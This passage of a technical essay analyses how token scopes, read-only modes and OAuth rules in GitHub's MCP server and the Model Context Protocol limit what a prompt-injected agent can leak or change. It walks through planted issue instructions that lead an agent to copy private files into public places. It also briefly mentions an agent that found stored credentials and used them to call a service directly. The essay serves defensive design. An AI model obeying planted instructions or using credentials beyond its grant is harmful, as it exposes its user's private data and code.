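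The other defense checks what the agent sends out. GitHub (2025) announced that the remote server scans tool calls to public repositories for secrets, meaning tokens, keys and credentials, and blocks any call that contains one. A salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like any of these, so the scan would probably have let the pull request through.

### One task under four settings

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples has a public repository, `game`, and private ones, including `billing`. She asks an agent to close duplicate issues in `game`, where a stranger has planted instructions to copy private files into a public place. To test only the access controls, assume that the model obeys the stranger, the host approves every call, and the agent has no tools besides those on GitHub's server.

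The broad token is a classic token with the `repo` scope. The one-repository token is a fine-grained token limited to the `game` repository, with read and write access to its code, issues and pull requests. The outcomes below are inferred from GitHub's documentation and were not tested.

| Setting | Can read | Can write | Can disclose publicly | Can it close duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, broad token | Every repository she can read | Every repository she can change | Private files and issues | Yes |
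| Read-only mode, broad token | Every repository she can read | Nothing | Nothing through this server | No |
| All tools, one-repository token | `game` and all public repositories | `game` | Nothing from her private repositories | Yes |
| Read-only mode, one-repository token | `game` and all public repositories | Nothing | Nothing from her private repositories | No |

The first setting recreates the conditions of the demonstration. It also allows damage that Invariant Labs didn't attempt, such as deleting files in `billing` or merging a bad change.

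Read-only mode with the broad token blocks the pull request, but the agent can still fetch private files into the conversation. If the host also offers a web browser, an email tool or a shell, the agent can use it to send the files out, because GitHub's read-only mode doesn't affect those tools. With a shell, the agent might also find the broad token in a configuration file and call GitHub directly, much as the PocketOS agent called Railway. Read-only mode therefore protects well against unwanted changes but only weakly against disclosure, unless GitHub's server is the agent's only connection to the outside.

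With the one-repository token, GitHub refuses the request for a file in `billing`, so the private text never enters the conversation and no other tool can pass it on. But the planted instructions could still lead the agent to push malicious code to `game` and merge it, which could be worse for people who download the game than the disclosure of its author's salary. Used alone, the token protects the developer's secrets better than read-only mode does, but it leaves the game's code less protected.

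Using both limits prevents both kinds of harm through this server, but she has to close the duplicates herself. A better choice for this task than any of the four would be to keep the token limited to `game` and let it write issues but only read code. The agent could then close duplicates but couldn't push code or merge a pull request.

### Why a switch on file reading can't protect a private repository

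These two calls, the first to a public repository and the second to a private one, use the same tool:

```json
{"name": "get_file_contents",
 "arguments": {"owner": "dana", "repo": "game", "path": "README.md"}}

{"name": "get_file_contents",
 "arguments": {"owner": "dana", "repo": "billing", "path": "README.md"}}
```

A switch on `get_file_contents` allows both calls or blocks both. Allowing only the first requires a check that reads the `owner` and `repo` arguments. Nothing in the call indicates that `billing` is private, so the check also needs either a list of permitted repositories or a way to look up whether a repository is private.

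Turning off the tool would also block reading in `game`, and an agent could still read code in `billing` with other tools. `get_commit` can return the full text of a change, `pull_request_read` can return the changes in a pull request, and `search_code` can search for code across repositories.

Even an ideal choice of switches has this problem. To close duplicates, the agent needs only `list_issues` and `issue_write`. If the developer turns off every other tool but keeps the broad token, the agent can no longer read private files. It can still list the issues in `billing` and copy them into a new issue in `game`. This could be a serious leak, because private bug reports may describe customers or unfixed security holes. The leak is possible because the agent can use the two tools it needs on both repositories.

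Invariant Labs' proposed rule compares the `owner` and `repo` arguments of successive calls in a session and blocks a call that moves to a different repository. This would have stopped the demonstration when the agent first tried to open a private repository by name. A hook in Claude Code could apply a similar rule. But some GitHub tools have no `repo` argument. For example, `search_code` takes a query, and any repository name is inside the query text, so the rule would have to interpret the query or exclude the tool.

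GitHub has built an argument check into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on repository tasks. A workflow's author can list permitted repositories, or enter `public` to exclude all private ones. A component that can interpret GitHub's data inspects the arguments and responses. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the check can narrow what the workflow's token allows but can't widen it. According to GitHub's reference page, if the author omits the list, the workflow can use every repository the token reaches.

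Such a check can separate `game` from `billing` even with a broad token, if the agent can't bypass it. It is less useful when a workflow needs both repositories. GitHub Next tracks which data came from a private repository but doesn't yet stop an agent from writing that data somewhere public, and it says integrity filtering can't prevent leaks across repositories.

### What a one-repository token still permits, and what it costs

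Even with a token for `game` alone, an agent allowed to write issues there could follow a stranger's instructions to close a genuine security report as a duplicate, or to rewrite it so that nobody can act on it. The agent would make these changes on the developer's authority, because a personal access token belongs to the user who created it. The token also lets the agent read every public repository on GitHub, including any where an attacker has planted malicious instructions.

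An agent could leak a private repository's contents even if its token covers only that repository. With a token for `billing` alone, the agent can't publish the contents in `game`. But if the developer also granted the token permission to write *gists*, short files that belong to a user instead of a repository, the agent could publish them there. The server's `create_gist` tool takes the text and a setting that makes it public. Developers therefore need to choose account permissions carefully even for a token limited to one repository.

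To set up such a token, the developer has to choose an expiry date, an owner, the repositories and each permission, and she may not know which permissions a tool needs until a call fails. An organization can require an administrator to approve the token, which can read only public resources until then. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens. A developer with 20 repositories and three assistants would need 60 to give each assistant a separate token for each repository.

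GitHub's README recommends separate tokens for separate projects. It also explains how to store a token so that it's "reusable across different MCP hosts". A developer who does both will have narrowly scoped tokens, but her assistants will share them.

A single-repository token is a bigger problem for tasks that span repositories. Suppose a bug in `game` originates in a private repository with the code for its online service. An agent with access only to `game` can't find the cause. The developer can select both repositories if they have the same owner, but then the agent can again read private code and write in public, which are the permissions the demonstration exploited. Giving the agent a separate token for each repository doesn't help if it uses both in the same conversation, because the model can copy text from one repository to the other. She could instead have one session read the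 private code with a read-only token, check its summary herself, and pass it to a second session that can write only to `game`. This is safer but slower, and it depends on her noticing anything private in the summary.

A fine-grained token can't cover two organizations, and a user can't use one to contribute to a public repository where she isn't a member, as many open-source contributors do. GitHub says it is working on these gaps. For now, an outside contributor needs another kind of credential, often a classic token. Giving it only the `public_repo` scope would keep her private repositories out of reach, but GitHub's server hides write tools such as `create_or_update_file` from a classic token without `repo`. To use those tools, she may have to grant `repo`, which also gives the agent full control of her private repositories.

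## Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

GitHub publishes what its `repo` scope permits, and GitHub's own server records which tools need it. A client that connects to an unfamiliar tool server has no information about what the server's scopes permit, which tools need them, or who issues its tokens. MCP's procedure for getting this information is built on OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to a user's account without the user's password. The 28 July 2026 version of MCP specifies how a client gets a token, how a server rejects a call that the token doesn't cover, and how the client then requests more access. Each server's developer decides what a scope permits and which tools need it.

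### From the first refusal to the tool call

Suppose the developer connects her assistant to a remote document server with one tool for reading files and another for writing them. The assistant's first request carries no token, so the server replies with a 401 error. A header in the reply gives the address of a metadata document and the scope to request, `files:read`.

The next step is *discovery*. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to use the metadata document to find the *authorization server*, which logs users in and issues tokens. The server's own metadata specifies where the client should send the user and where it should collect the token. The client also needs an identifier with that server, which it gets through one of three registration methods.

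The client then opens a browser window with a request that contains the scope and, in a field named `resource`, the address of the document server. After the developer logs in and approves, the authorization server sends back a code. The client exchanges the code for a token, repeating the `resource` field. The client must also prove it holds a secret it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't redeem it.

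From then on, the client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that it covers the operation. The assistant can now read files.

Later, the developer asks the assistant to correct a figure in a report. The model proposes a write, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
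```

This reply starts MCP's *step-up authorization*, in which the client sends the developer back to the authorization server for a token with more scopes and then retries the write.

| Step | What happens | Scopes the client then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First request; the server replies 401 and names `files:read` | None |
| 2 | The developer approves `files:read` | `files:read` |
| 3 | The assistant reads a file | `files:read` |
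| 4 | The assistant tries to write; the server replies 403 and names `files:write` | `files:read` |
| 5 | The developer approves both scopes | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| 6 | The client retries the write, which succeeds | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| 7 | The assistant reads another file | `files:read`, `files:write` |

In step 7, the assistant does the same kind of work as in step 3, but with a token that also lets it overwrite files.

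### Why permissions accumulate

The 403 reply lists only `files:write`, but the client requests that scope along with the ones it requested before, because a new token for `files:write` alone might not let it read files.

Ahmet Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, describes running into this problem in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. Soormally was testing a server with MCP's official TypeScript *SDK*, the library developers use to build clients and servers. The client started with the scope `employees:read`. When it tried to update a record, the server required `employees:write`, and the client replaced `employees:read` instead of keeping both. The next read failed, so the client switched back to `employees:read`, and the browser kept opening for another approval.

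At that time, MCP servers were expected to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each 403 response. Soormally objected that this departed from the underlying OAuth standard, in which the response describes the scopes needed for the requested resource. The approach also required servers to inspect the scopes a client already had. He proposed that servers state which scopes an operation needs and that clients keep track of the scopes they have accumulated.

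Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to treat the scopes in a challenge as "authoritative for satisfying the current request", which could mean that the client needed those scopes or that it should request only those. The July 2026 version resolves the ambiguity as Soormally had suggested, and the Model Context Protocol draft for the next version keeps the same rules.

The union is a sensible way to stop a client from repeatedly losing permissions it needs. But after one write early in a session, the agent keeps write access during all the reading that follows. If a file it reads in step 7 contains planted instructions to alter another document, the server will allow the change. In step 3, the same instructions would have led to a 403 and an approval request that the developer might have found odd.

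The authorization company WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The call proceeds because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. Step-up authorization applies only when a scope is missing, and MCP has no standard way for a server to require the user to confirm that she is still there.

The rule also refers to scopes the client previously *requested*, which may include some it never received. If the developer declined `files:delete` on an earlier approval page, a client that follows the rule literally will ask for it again the next time it needs another scope.

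Not all clients accumulate scopes this way. According to Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers*, which cites the November 2025 version of the specification, Claude combines the scopes in a 403 with those the server advertised at the start, but doesn't reliably carry forward scopes from earlier step-ups. An agent that began with `files:read` and gained `files:write` might therefore lose `files:write` when it asks for `files:delete`. Anthropic advises servers to repeat any scope the user still needs. GitHub's server does something similar, and one of its developers wrote in May 2026 that it would continue until at least the editor VS Code computed the union itself.

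### What expiry or a separate token would change

The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from a leak. This works against someone who steals only the access token. But the client may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for a new access token, normally with the same scopes, without asking the user. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that refresh tokens suit agents that continue working long after the user has left. For such an agent, the access token's expiry does very little to reduce accumulated permissions.

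A better time to drop accumulated scopes is when the refresh token has also expired or been revoked, because the user then has to approve access again anyway. The client could request only the server's initial scopes and build up from there. In a proposed change to the TypeScript SDK, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, the GitHub developer SamMorrowDrums (2026) noted that a proposal for the Python SDK would drop the accumulated scopes at this point and argued for a common rule. The July specification has no explicit rule for this case. Dropping them seems preferable, since the worst result is an extra approval request.

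A client can also obtain a separate token for the write and continue reading with the old one. The July text recommends accumulation but allows clients to handle a 403 in other appropriate ways. A separate token helps only if the client discards it after the write. If the client keeps both tokens and attaches the stronger one whenever the model proposes a write, a misled model can write as easily as it could with a combined token.

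Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, mainly propose working out in advance all the scopes a job needs and asking the user for them once. This keeps jobs from stopping halfway for lack of permission and spares the user repeated requests. They acknowledge that users may approve a long list without understanding it. They also recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the job ends.

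Neither approach fully prevents inattentive approval. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which is a reason not to ask at every step. But one early request for ten scopes gives the user much less context than a request for `files:write` just after she has asked for an edit. For an unpredictable job, asking when a scope is needed seems safer, if such requests are rare. For a fixed workflow that an administrator has reviewed, one combined request makes more sense.

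### Tokens for the wrong server

The `resource` field deals with a different risk. Suppose the same authorization server issues tokens for the document server and for a less secure server that stores meeting notes. The notes server receives the developer's token with every request, so an attacker who takes over the notes server can send that token to the document server. The token is genuine and may even include a scope name that the document server recognizes. To refuse it, the document server has to check the token's audience, which is the notes server.

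The audience check works only if the authorization server records the token's intended audience. Clients must send the `resource` field even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. A tool server that receives a token without a usable audience must verify some other way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the token.

The field identifies only the tool server, so despite its name, it doesn't limit which files or repositories the client can use. A company could limit access by project by giving each project's tool server its own address, since MCP allows addresses with paths, such as `https://mcp.example.com/billing`. The authorization server could then issue tokens that each work for only one project. The company would have more servers to configure but wouldn't need a new kind of scope.

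The audience rule also prevents *token passthrough*, in which a tool server accepts a token meant for a downstream service and forwards it. This shortcut would let the downstream service apply the developer's own permissions, but the client would then hold a token that works at that service directly and could bypass any checks or rate limits in the tool server.

Passthrough also makes logs less reliable. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the tool server may be unable to read a forwarded token and so be unable to identify the client that sent it. The downstream service's logs may attribute the request to a party other than the tool server. Someone with a stolen token could use the tool server as a relay to extract data, and investigators would have trouble tracing the route from either set of logs.

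Because MCP bans passthrough, the tool server deals with two tokens, which may grant different permissions. The client's token may contain only `files:read`, while the server's own credential for the storage service permits deletion. MCP doesn't require the server's credential to be as narrow as the client's token, so the server's code has to enforce the client's narrower limits. Without that check, the server becomes another confused deputy, because a client with read permission can delete files through it even though the server follows the passthrough rule.

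### Connections without scopes, and clients without guidance

Authorization is optional in MCP, so some connections have no scopes. A local server that uses *standard input and output*, the text channels between programs on one machine, cannot send a 401 or 403 because those are HTTP codes. A developer may therefore go through careful approval for a remote server while also running a local server that uses a full-access key from its environment.

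Servers that use the scheme can still issue broad tokens. A server should name the needed scopes in its first 401 response, but it doesn't have to. If it omits them, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata. If that list contains `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:delete`, an assistant that only needs to read files also requests permission to write and delete them.

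According to the guidance, this fallback exists because a general-purpose client rarely knows enough about a particular server to choose scopes well. Requesting every scope leaves the choice to the user and the authorization server. That works only if the approval page lets the user remove individual scopes or the authorization server removes some itself. Otherwise the user must accept the whole list or do without the tool.

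As a safeguard, MCP's `scopes_supported` field should list only the scopes needed for basic use, and clients should make step-up requests for the rest. MCP's guidance lists publishing every possible scope in this field as a common mistake, which is easy to make because the field's name suggests a complete list. Servers can avoid the problem by naming a small set of scopes in the 401 response, which takes precedence over `scopes_supported`.

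### Which scope does a tool need?

MCP has no standard mapping from tools to scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (February 2026) described the existing rules as implementable but lacking guidance on how to define or manage scopes for tools. The July version of MCP did not add a mapping, and in August Jia and Peng wrote that MCP still had no standard way to advertise each tool's scopes.

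An individual draft by two Huawei authors proposes an optional `security` field in each tool's description, listing the scopes the tool requires. A client could then see before a call that `write_file` needs `files:write`. The draft is not an adopted standard, and a fixed list wouldn't fit every tool. On GitHub's server, the scopes for some calls depend on the arguments, such as whether a repository is public or private. A fixed list would require too many scopes for some of these calls or too few for others.

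Server developers have also asked for help from the SDKs. pcarleton's *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls* says they had to write their own code to read the raw message, find the tool's name, compare scopes and construct the 403. The server has to check scopes before the tool starts to run. Anthropic's guide explains that after that point, the SDK will wrap the tool's result in a successful HTTP reply, and an error inside that reply doesn't cause Claude to request authorization. Claude instead passes the error text to the model and continues.

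SamMorrowDrums' proposal would let a developer declare scopes when registering a tool, and the SDK would check them before running it. The proposal was still open in late May 2026, when pcarleton's request also awaited a decision. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since merged the proposal. Client-side support has progressed further. *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (koic, 2026) changed the Ruby SDK in June so that a client can respond to a 403 by asking for more permission, but it doesn't help a server decide which scope a tool needs.

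Even a simple declaration of required scopes can let through a token that lacks one of them. The proposal lets a developer list broader scopes that also satisfy a requirement, so that `repo` can stand in for `repo:read`, but the check accepts any scope on this list. If a tool needs both `repo:read` and `user:read`, and the developer lists `repo` as an alternative, a token with only `repo` will pass although it lacks `user:read`. SamMorrowDrums recognized the problem and suggested that developers might always need an option to write their own test.

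Vendors have made their own mappings from scopes to tools. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes a server that filters its tool list by the token's scopes, much as GitHub's server does for classic tokens. This works almost like a tool switch that applies in every client using the token.

### Scopes for tools, fields and resources

One scope per tool is the easiest scheme to understand, but it has the same weakness as a tool switch. A scope for `get_file_contents` allows an agent to read files in both `game` and `billing`.

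A server can define narrower scopes, and MCP allows it to choose the required scope based on a call's arguments. A write to `game` might need `game:write`, and a write to `billing` might need `billing:write`. But the number of scopes grows quickly. A server with 12 tools and 20 repositories needs 12 scopes if each tool has one, and 240 if each tool has one per repository. Grouping the tools into reading and writing reduces the 240 to 40, but that is still a long list for an approval page, and each new repository adds two.

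WunderGraph instead attaches scopes to data fields. Its tools run queries in GraphQL, a language in which each request lists the fields to return, and a single tool may use dozens of fields. Soormally's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* gives the example of a tool that reads `topSecretFacts` and `employee`. The first field requires `read:fact` or `read:all`. The second requires either `read:all` or both `read:employee` and `read:private`. The server combines these requirements into four acceptable sets of scopes, then requests the set with the fewest scopes missing from the client's token.

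| Acceptable set | Missing if the client has `read:employee` and `read:private` | Missing if the client has none |
|---|---|---|
| `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
| `read:fact`, `read:all` | 2 | 2 |
| `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
| `read:all` | 1 | 1 |

In Soormally's example, the client already has two of the scopes. Three sets tie for the fewest additional scopes, and the server picks the first, so the client has to add only `read:fact`. But by the same rule, a client with none of these scopes would have to request `read:all`, because that is a single scope. Minimizing the number of additional scopes can therefore grant the most additional permission. To enforce least privilege, a server would have to rank scopes by what they permit.

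Soormally also presents it as an advantage that an agent can obtain the missing scopes without a human in the loop. This is convenient for unattended work, but the protection then depends entirely on the authorization server's policy. If the server grants every such request automatically, a misled agent can learn from the 403 which scopes to request and then get them.

Field scopes separate salaries from job titles, but they don't by themselves separate one employee's salary from another's. OAuth has a more expressive format for such cases, *Rich Authorization Requests*, standardized in RFC 9396 in 2023. Instead of a short string, the client sends structured objects in a parameter named `authorization_details`. The following object, with an invented type, asks to read and write issues in one repository:

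```json
[{
  "type": "repository_access",
  "actions": ["read", "write"],
  "datatypes": ["issues"],
  "identifier": "dana/game"
}]
```

The approval page could show the developer the repository and the actions, and the token could be limited to both. One type covers all 20 repositories, so nobody has to define a new scope when she creates another. An object can also contain values such as a maximum payment, which would be clumsy to encode in scope names.

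| Method | Can it permit issue writing in `game` only? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One scope per tool | No | Covers every repository |
| Scopes for fields | Not by themselves | Complicated combinations |
| Scopes for resources | Yes | Many scope names |
| Authorization details | Yes | Client and servers must understand the type |

The drawback in the last row is serious for MCP because its clients connect to servers that are new to them. A client can copy an unfamiliar scope from a 403 response into its next request, but to build an authorization object it needs the type's fields and the values to put in them. The July specification doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it uses, and its 403 response has a place for scopes but none for these objects. Lombardo (2025) drafted an OAuth extension that lets a server report missing `authorization_details` when it refuses a request. With an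 extension like this, a tool server could send the client the exact object to request, and the client could copy it into its next request as it now does with a scope.

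## How an MCP server learns which client is calling

A scope limits what a token permits but not which program uses it. If three assistants all hold tokens for `files:write`, the document server's operator may want to know which one overwrote a report, or to accept writes from only one of them. The message may include a name that the client gives itself, and the server may be able to use the token to look up the *client ID*, the identifier the client used when it asked the authorization server for the token.

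Parecki and Smith note in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026) that the client ID can appear in the access token or in the authorization server's reply when another server queries it about a token. With a bearer token, the ID identifies only the client that obtained the token, which may not be the program using it.

How much the ID proves depends on how the client got it.

| Means of identification | What it establishes | Identifies the maker? | Identifies one installation? |
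|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Nothing about the client | No | No |
| `clientInfo` | What the client calls itself | No | No |
| ID from dynamic registration | Which earlier registration this is | No | Usually, at one authorization server |
| Pre-registered ID | Which prior arrangement this is | If the maker registered it and the client proves it holds a secret | Only if each installation has its own registration |
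| Metadata document | That the code went to an address the maker listed | Yes for web clients, not reliably for local programs | No |
| Metadata document with a signing key | That the holder of the maker's key took part | Yes | No |
| Attestation | That a trusted party vouched for this copy of the software | Yes, if the server trusts that party | Yes |

None of these methods identifies an individual running agent, because one installation can run several agents under the same client ID. They don't identify the user either; the authorization server does that when the user logs in.

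### The name in `clientInfo`

Before the July 2026 version of MCP, a client identified itself once, in a handshake at the start of a connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the new version removes the handshake and asks clients to send `clientInfo`, which contains the client's name and version, with every request. A server must reject a request that omits the protocol version, but it can't reject one as malformed for omitting `clientInfo`.

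The field is meant for display, logging and debugging. If a document server starts receiving broken requests, its operator can check whether they all come from version 1.3 of one assistant. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers not to rely on the name for security or let it change their behavior. Both are "SHOULD NOT" rules, which in standards language allow exceptions, so a server that blocks clients by name doesn't necessarily violate the specification. But the block would be nearly useless, because a client's developer can get around it by changing one string.

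A local server that uses standard input and output may have no information about the client except `clientInfo`, because without MCP's authorization scheme there is no client ID to look up.

### Dynamic registration

In Dynamic Client Registration, a client sends a description of itself to a public address at the authorization server and gets back a new client ID, sometimes with a secret. Parecki's *Evolution not Revolution* shows a sample request containing the name "Claude" and the address of Claude's logo, but any program could send the same request. The ID and secret can show that the same party has returned, but they are no evidence of who made the software.

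Parecki (2026) warns that a fake app can produce an approval page identical to the real app's. Signed statements from a trusted party or evidence from the device could distinguish the fake app from the real one, but only if legitimate developers opt in to the extra work. Until most do, an authorization server that refuses clients without either will also refuse many genuine ones.

Dynamic registration also makes it hard to act against a particular product. Auth0's *Client ID Metadata Documents Are the Future of MCP Client Registration* (2025) points out that if 10,000 people use the same app, the authorization server may store 10,000 registrations. If the server's operator learns that one assistant leaks tokens, the operator has no single ID to block, and blocking by name would catch only the copies registered under their real name.

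The other problems are operational. The authorization server has to keep a growing database and decide when to delete old entries, and anyone can flood its public registration address with requests. The client has to store separate credentials for each authorization server. The July version of MCP forbids the client from reusing those credentials with a different authorization server and requires it to register again if a tool server switches to another one.

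An August 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog distinguished these operational problems from impersonation. The distinction is useful because the replacement for dynamic registration solves most of the operational problems but only partly prevents impersonation. Parecki co-wrote the replacement, so he isn't a neutral critic, but the weaknesses he describes follow directly from letting clients describe themselves.

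The July version deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for authorization servers that don't yet support the alternative. MCP's policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. In the meantime, the alternative protects an authorization server less if the server also offers dynamic registration, because an impostor can choose that weaker method.

### Pre-registration

A client's developer can instead register it with each authorization server in advance. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* recommends trying this first, before metadata documents and dynamic registration. If none of the three is available, the client asks the user to enter the client's details.

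A pre-registered ID isn't secret, so it reliably identifies the maker only if the client also proves that it holds a credential. This is practical for a web service that keeps the credential on its own computers, but a secret shipped in every copy of a desktop program won't stay secret. A company could register each installation separately with its own secret, which would tell the installations apart, but someone would have to manage all those credentials.

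The larger obstacle is that MCP clients often connect to servers their developers have never heard of. A server may not even exist when the client ships, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) observe in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. Registering ten clients with 1,000 authorization servers would also take 10,000 registrations.

### A metadata document, step by step

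With a *Client ID Metadata Document*, those ten developers would each publish one file. The client ID is the file's web address. Suppose the developer uses an assistant that runs on a website, `assistant.example`, whose maker has published this document:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
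}
```

The `redirect_uris` field lists the addresses to which an authorization server may send the code that the client exchanges for a token. Registration then happens during the login:

1. The assistant reads the authorization server's metadata, which shows that the server supports these documents.
2. It sends the developer's browser there with the document's address as the client ID and `https://assistant.example/callback` as the return address.
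3. The developer logs in, and the authorization server fetches the document.
4. The server checks that the document contains the required fields, that its `client_id` exactly matches the address the server fetched, and that it lists the return address. The server may also check the domain against its own policy.
5. The server shows the developer an approval page with the client's name. It must also show the hostname of the return address.
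6. She approves, the server sends the code to the return address, and the assistant exchanges it for a token.

The authorization server can keep a copy of the document for later logins, and the client can use the same ID at any other authorization server that supports the method.

Most of the protection comes from checking the return address. If a phishing site presents the assistant's client ID with its own return address, the server won't find that address in the document and will reject the request. If the site gives the assistant's return address, the code will go to the assistant.

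The phishing site can still publish its own document with "Example Assistant" as the name and a copy of the logo. Auth0 overstates what the server has checked when it describes the name on the approval page as verified. Parecki and Smith treat names and logos as the client's own claims and recommend that the page also show the hostname of the client ID. They allow the server to hide the name and logo until someone has reviewed the client. The method proves that the client controls a domain, so it helps only if the user or the server's operator knows which domain to expect.

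The client's identity also depends on the domain for as long as anyone uses the client. If the maker lets the domain expire, whoever buys it can take over the identity. If the maker's website copies any part of the document describing the client from the requested web address, an outsider might be able to create a client under the maker's domain and choose its return address.

Fetching an address supplied by a stranger also creates a new risk for the authorization server, because the address might belong to a private system on the server's own network. Parecki and Smith forbid fetching from addresses reserved for private use. Carleton and Parecki recommend waiting until the user has logged in, as in step 3, so that anonymous visitors can't trigger a fetch.

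### Why a local program can pass as another client

A coding assistant on the developer's own machine usually has no website where it can receive the authorization code, so it listens at `localhost`, an address that always means the machine itself. Its metadata document lists a `localhost` return address.

Other programs on the developer's machine can also listen at the return address. A matching address therefore shows that the authorization code will go to that machine, but not which program will receive it. If another program presents the assistant's client ID, the server fetches the assistant's genuine metadata document and the developer sees the assistant's name. Checking the port number doesn't solve this, because OAuth allows local programs to use randomly assigned ports. The secret that protects the code in transit doesn't help either, because it ties the code to the program that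 started the login, which in this case is the impostor.

Carleton and Parecki acknowledged this limit, noted that dynamic registration shares it, and left a full solution out of their proposal. The July version of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends an extra warning for clients that use only `localhost` return addresses. But the genuine assistant also returns to `localhost`, so it will trigger the same warning and show the same hostname as an impostor. A developer who sees the warning every time she connects a legitimate coding assistant will probably learn to ignore it.

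The danger to an individual user is limited, because the impostor must already be running on her machine, where it may be able to find stored tokens anyway, as the agent at PocketOS did. She must also approve the login, unless the authorization server remembers her earlier approval and skips the approval page. The weakness matters more to a server operator who relies on client IDs to keep unapproved software out.

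### Signing keys and attestation

A stronger form of metadata document includes a public key or a link to one. The maker keeps the matching private key, and the client uses it to sign a statement when it exchanges the code for a token. This suits the assistant at `assistant.example`, whose maker can keep the key on its own computers. An impostor that copies the client ID can't produce the signature. The key identifies the maker but not the installation, because the client signs with the same key for every user.

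The document may also allow the client to connect without a signature, so that it works with authorization servers that don't support signing. The published key adds no protection at those servers.

A desktop assistant can't safely include the maker's private key, because anyone who downloads the program could extract it. Carleton and Parecki suggest that the maker run a service that signs short-lived statements for its desktop clients, perhaps only after the user logs in to her account with the maker. An impostor might still be able to relay its requests through that service, so they present this as a way to make impersonation harder.

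*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes *attestation*, in which each installation of a client generates its own key pair. The installation sends the public key to a *client attester*, usually the maker's own service, along with any evidence that it is genuine. If the attester accepts the evidence, it signs a statement that includes the client ID and the public key. The installation presents this statement to the authorization server with a fresh proof signed with its private key, so a program that copies only the statement can't use it.

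An installation can also present its attestation directly to the server that holds the data. If a tool server supports this, its operator could learn which installation is making a call, not just which client originally obtained the token. MCP's July text allows authorization servers to require attestation but doesn't make it standard.

An attestation's value depends on the evidence behind it, and Looker and colleagues leave the choice of evidence outside their specification. Apple and Google offer services that help an app's maker check whether a copy on a phone is genuine. This is harder on desktop computers, and *Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2025), a set of slides for a November 2025 meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists no established method for desktop clients. It suggests, among other options, that companies install a credential through the software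 that manages their employees' computers. That could work for a company's own machines but not for the public's. This is a serious gap for MCP because so many coding assistants run on desktops.

Even perfect attestation would show only that the client software is genuine. Genuine software can still follow a stranger's instructions, as Claude Desktop did in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

### How approval for one client can carry over to another

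Some MCP servers are *proxies* that connect clients to another company's service. Suppose the document server stores its files with a storage company whose authorization server accepts only pre-registered clients. The document server registers there once and uses that fixed client ID for all its clients. It also lets MCP clients register with it dynamically, so it can tell them apart, while the storage company sees only the document server's ID.

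When the developer first connects her assistant, the storage company asks her to approve the document server's access and stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. If a different client later starts a login through the document server, the storage company receives the same client ID, finds the cookie and skips its approval page. Unless the document server asks for her approval itself, the second client gets a token that lets it use her storage account through the document server, even though she may only have followed a link.

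This is the MCP form of the confused deputy problem. The developer gave the document server authority to act for her, and it used that authority for a client she hadn't chosen. The storage company couldn't have prevented this by checking the client ID more carefully, because the ID was correct.

The flaw arises only when the proxy has a fixed ID at the outside service, clients can register dynamically with the proxy, a cookie records the user's approval, and the proxy doesn't get separate approval for each client. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires proxies to get that separate approval. The proxy must keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the outside service. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own approval page with the client's name, the permissions requested from the outside service, and the return address.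 A cookie can record the decision, but it has to be tied to that client ID.

With this check, the second client's login stops at a page the developer hasn't seen before, but she still has to notice that something is wrong. Under dynamic registration, the client chooses the name shown on that page, so the return address is better evidence of which client is calling.

The July specification states the rule for dynamically registered clients, but the same reasoning applies to a proxy that accepts any metadata document. An unfamiliar client could present a valid document and benefit from the same cookie, so separate approvals are still needed after switching registration methods. For desktop clients, remembering approvals by client ID is also risky, because an impostor using an approved ID would be treated as approved.

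Parecki and Smith also require an authorization server that remembers a user's approval to tie that approval to both the client ID and the resource. Approval for an assistant to use the document server then doesn't carry over to the notes server.

### Open registration or an approved list

An authorization server can accept any client with a valid metadata document, or only those on an approved list. Carleton and Parecki argue that MCP is valuable because it connects clients and servers whose developers have no prior relationship. With open registration, a developer can try a new assistant on the day it comes out, or use one she wrote herself if she can host the document. With an approved list, she has to wait for each server's operator to add the assistant. Lists also favor well-known companies, and a service could use its list to exclude a competitor's assistant.

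A server operator may be responsible for data that an unknown client could store carelessly or send elsewhere. Users can't easily judge this risk from a name and a domain on an approval page. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that server developers commonly want to restrict access to clients they trust. Metadata documents make a list of trusted clients easier to maintain, because one address covers every copy of a product. A company can put the list in its employee login system without the client's maker having to change anything.

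There are policies between the two. The Model Context Protocol draft mentions checking a domain's reputation or age. Parecki and Smith suggest relaxing the approval page as more people use a client:

| Stage | What the approval page shows |
|---|---|
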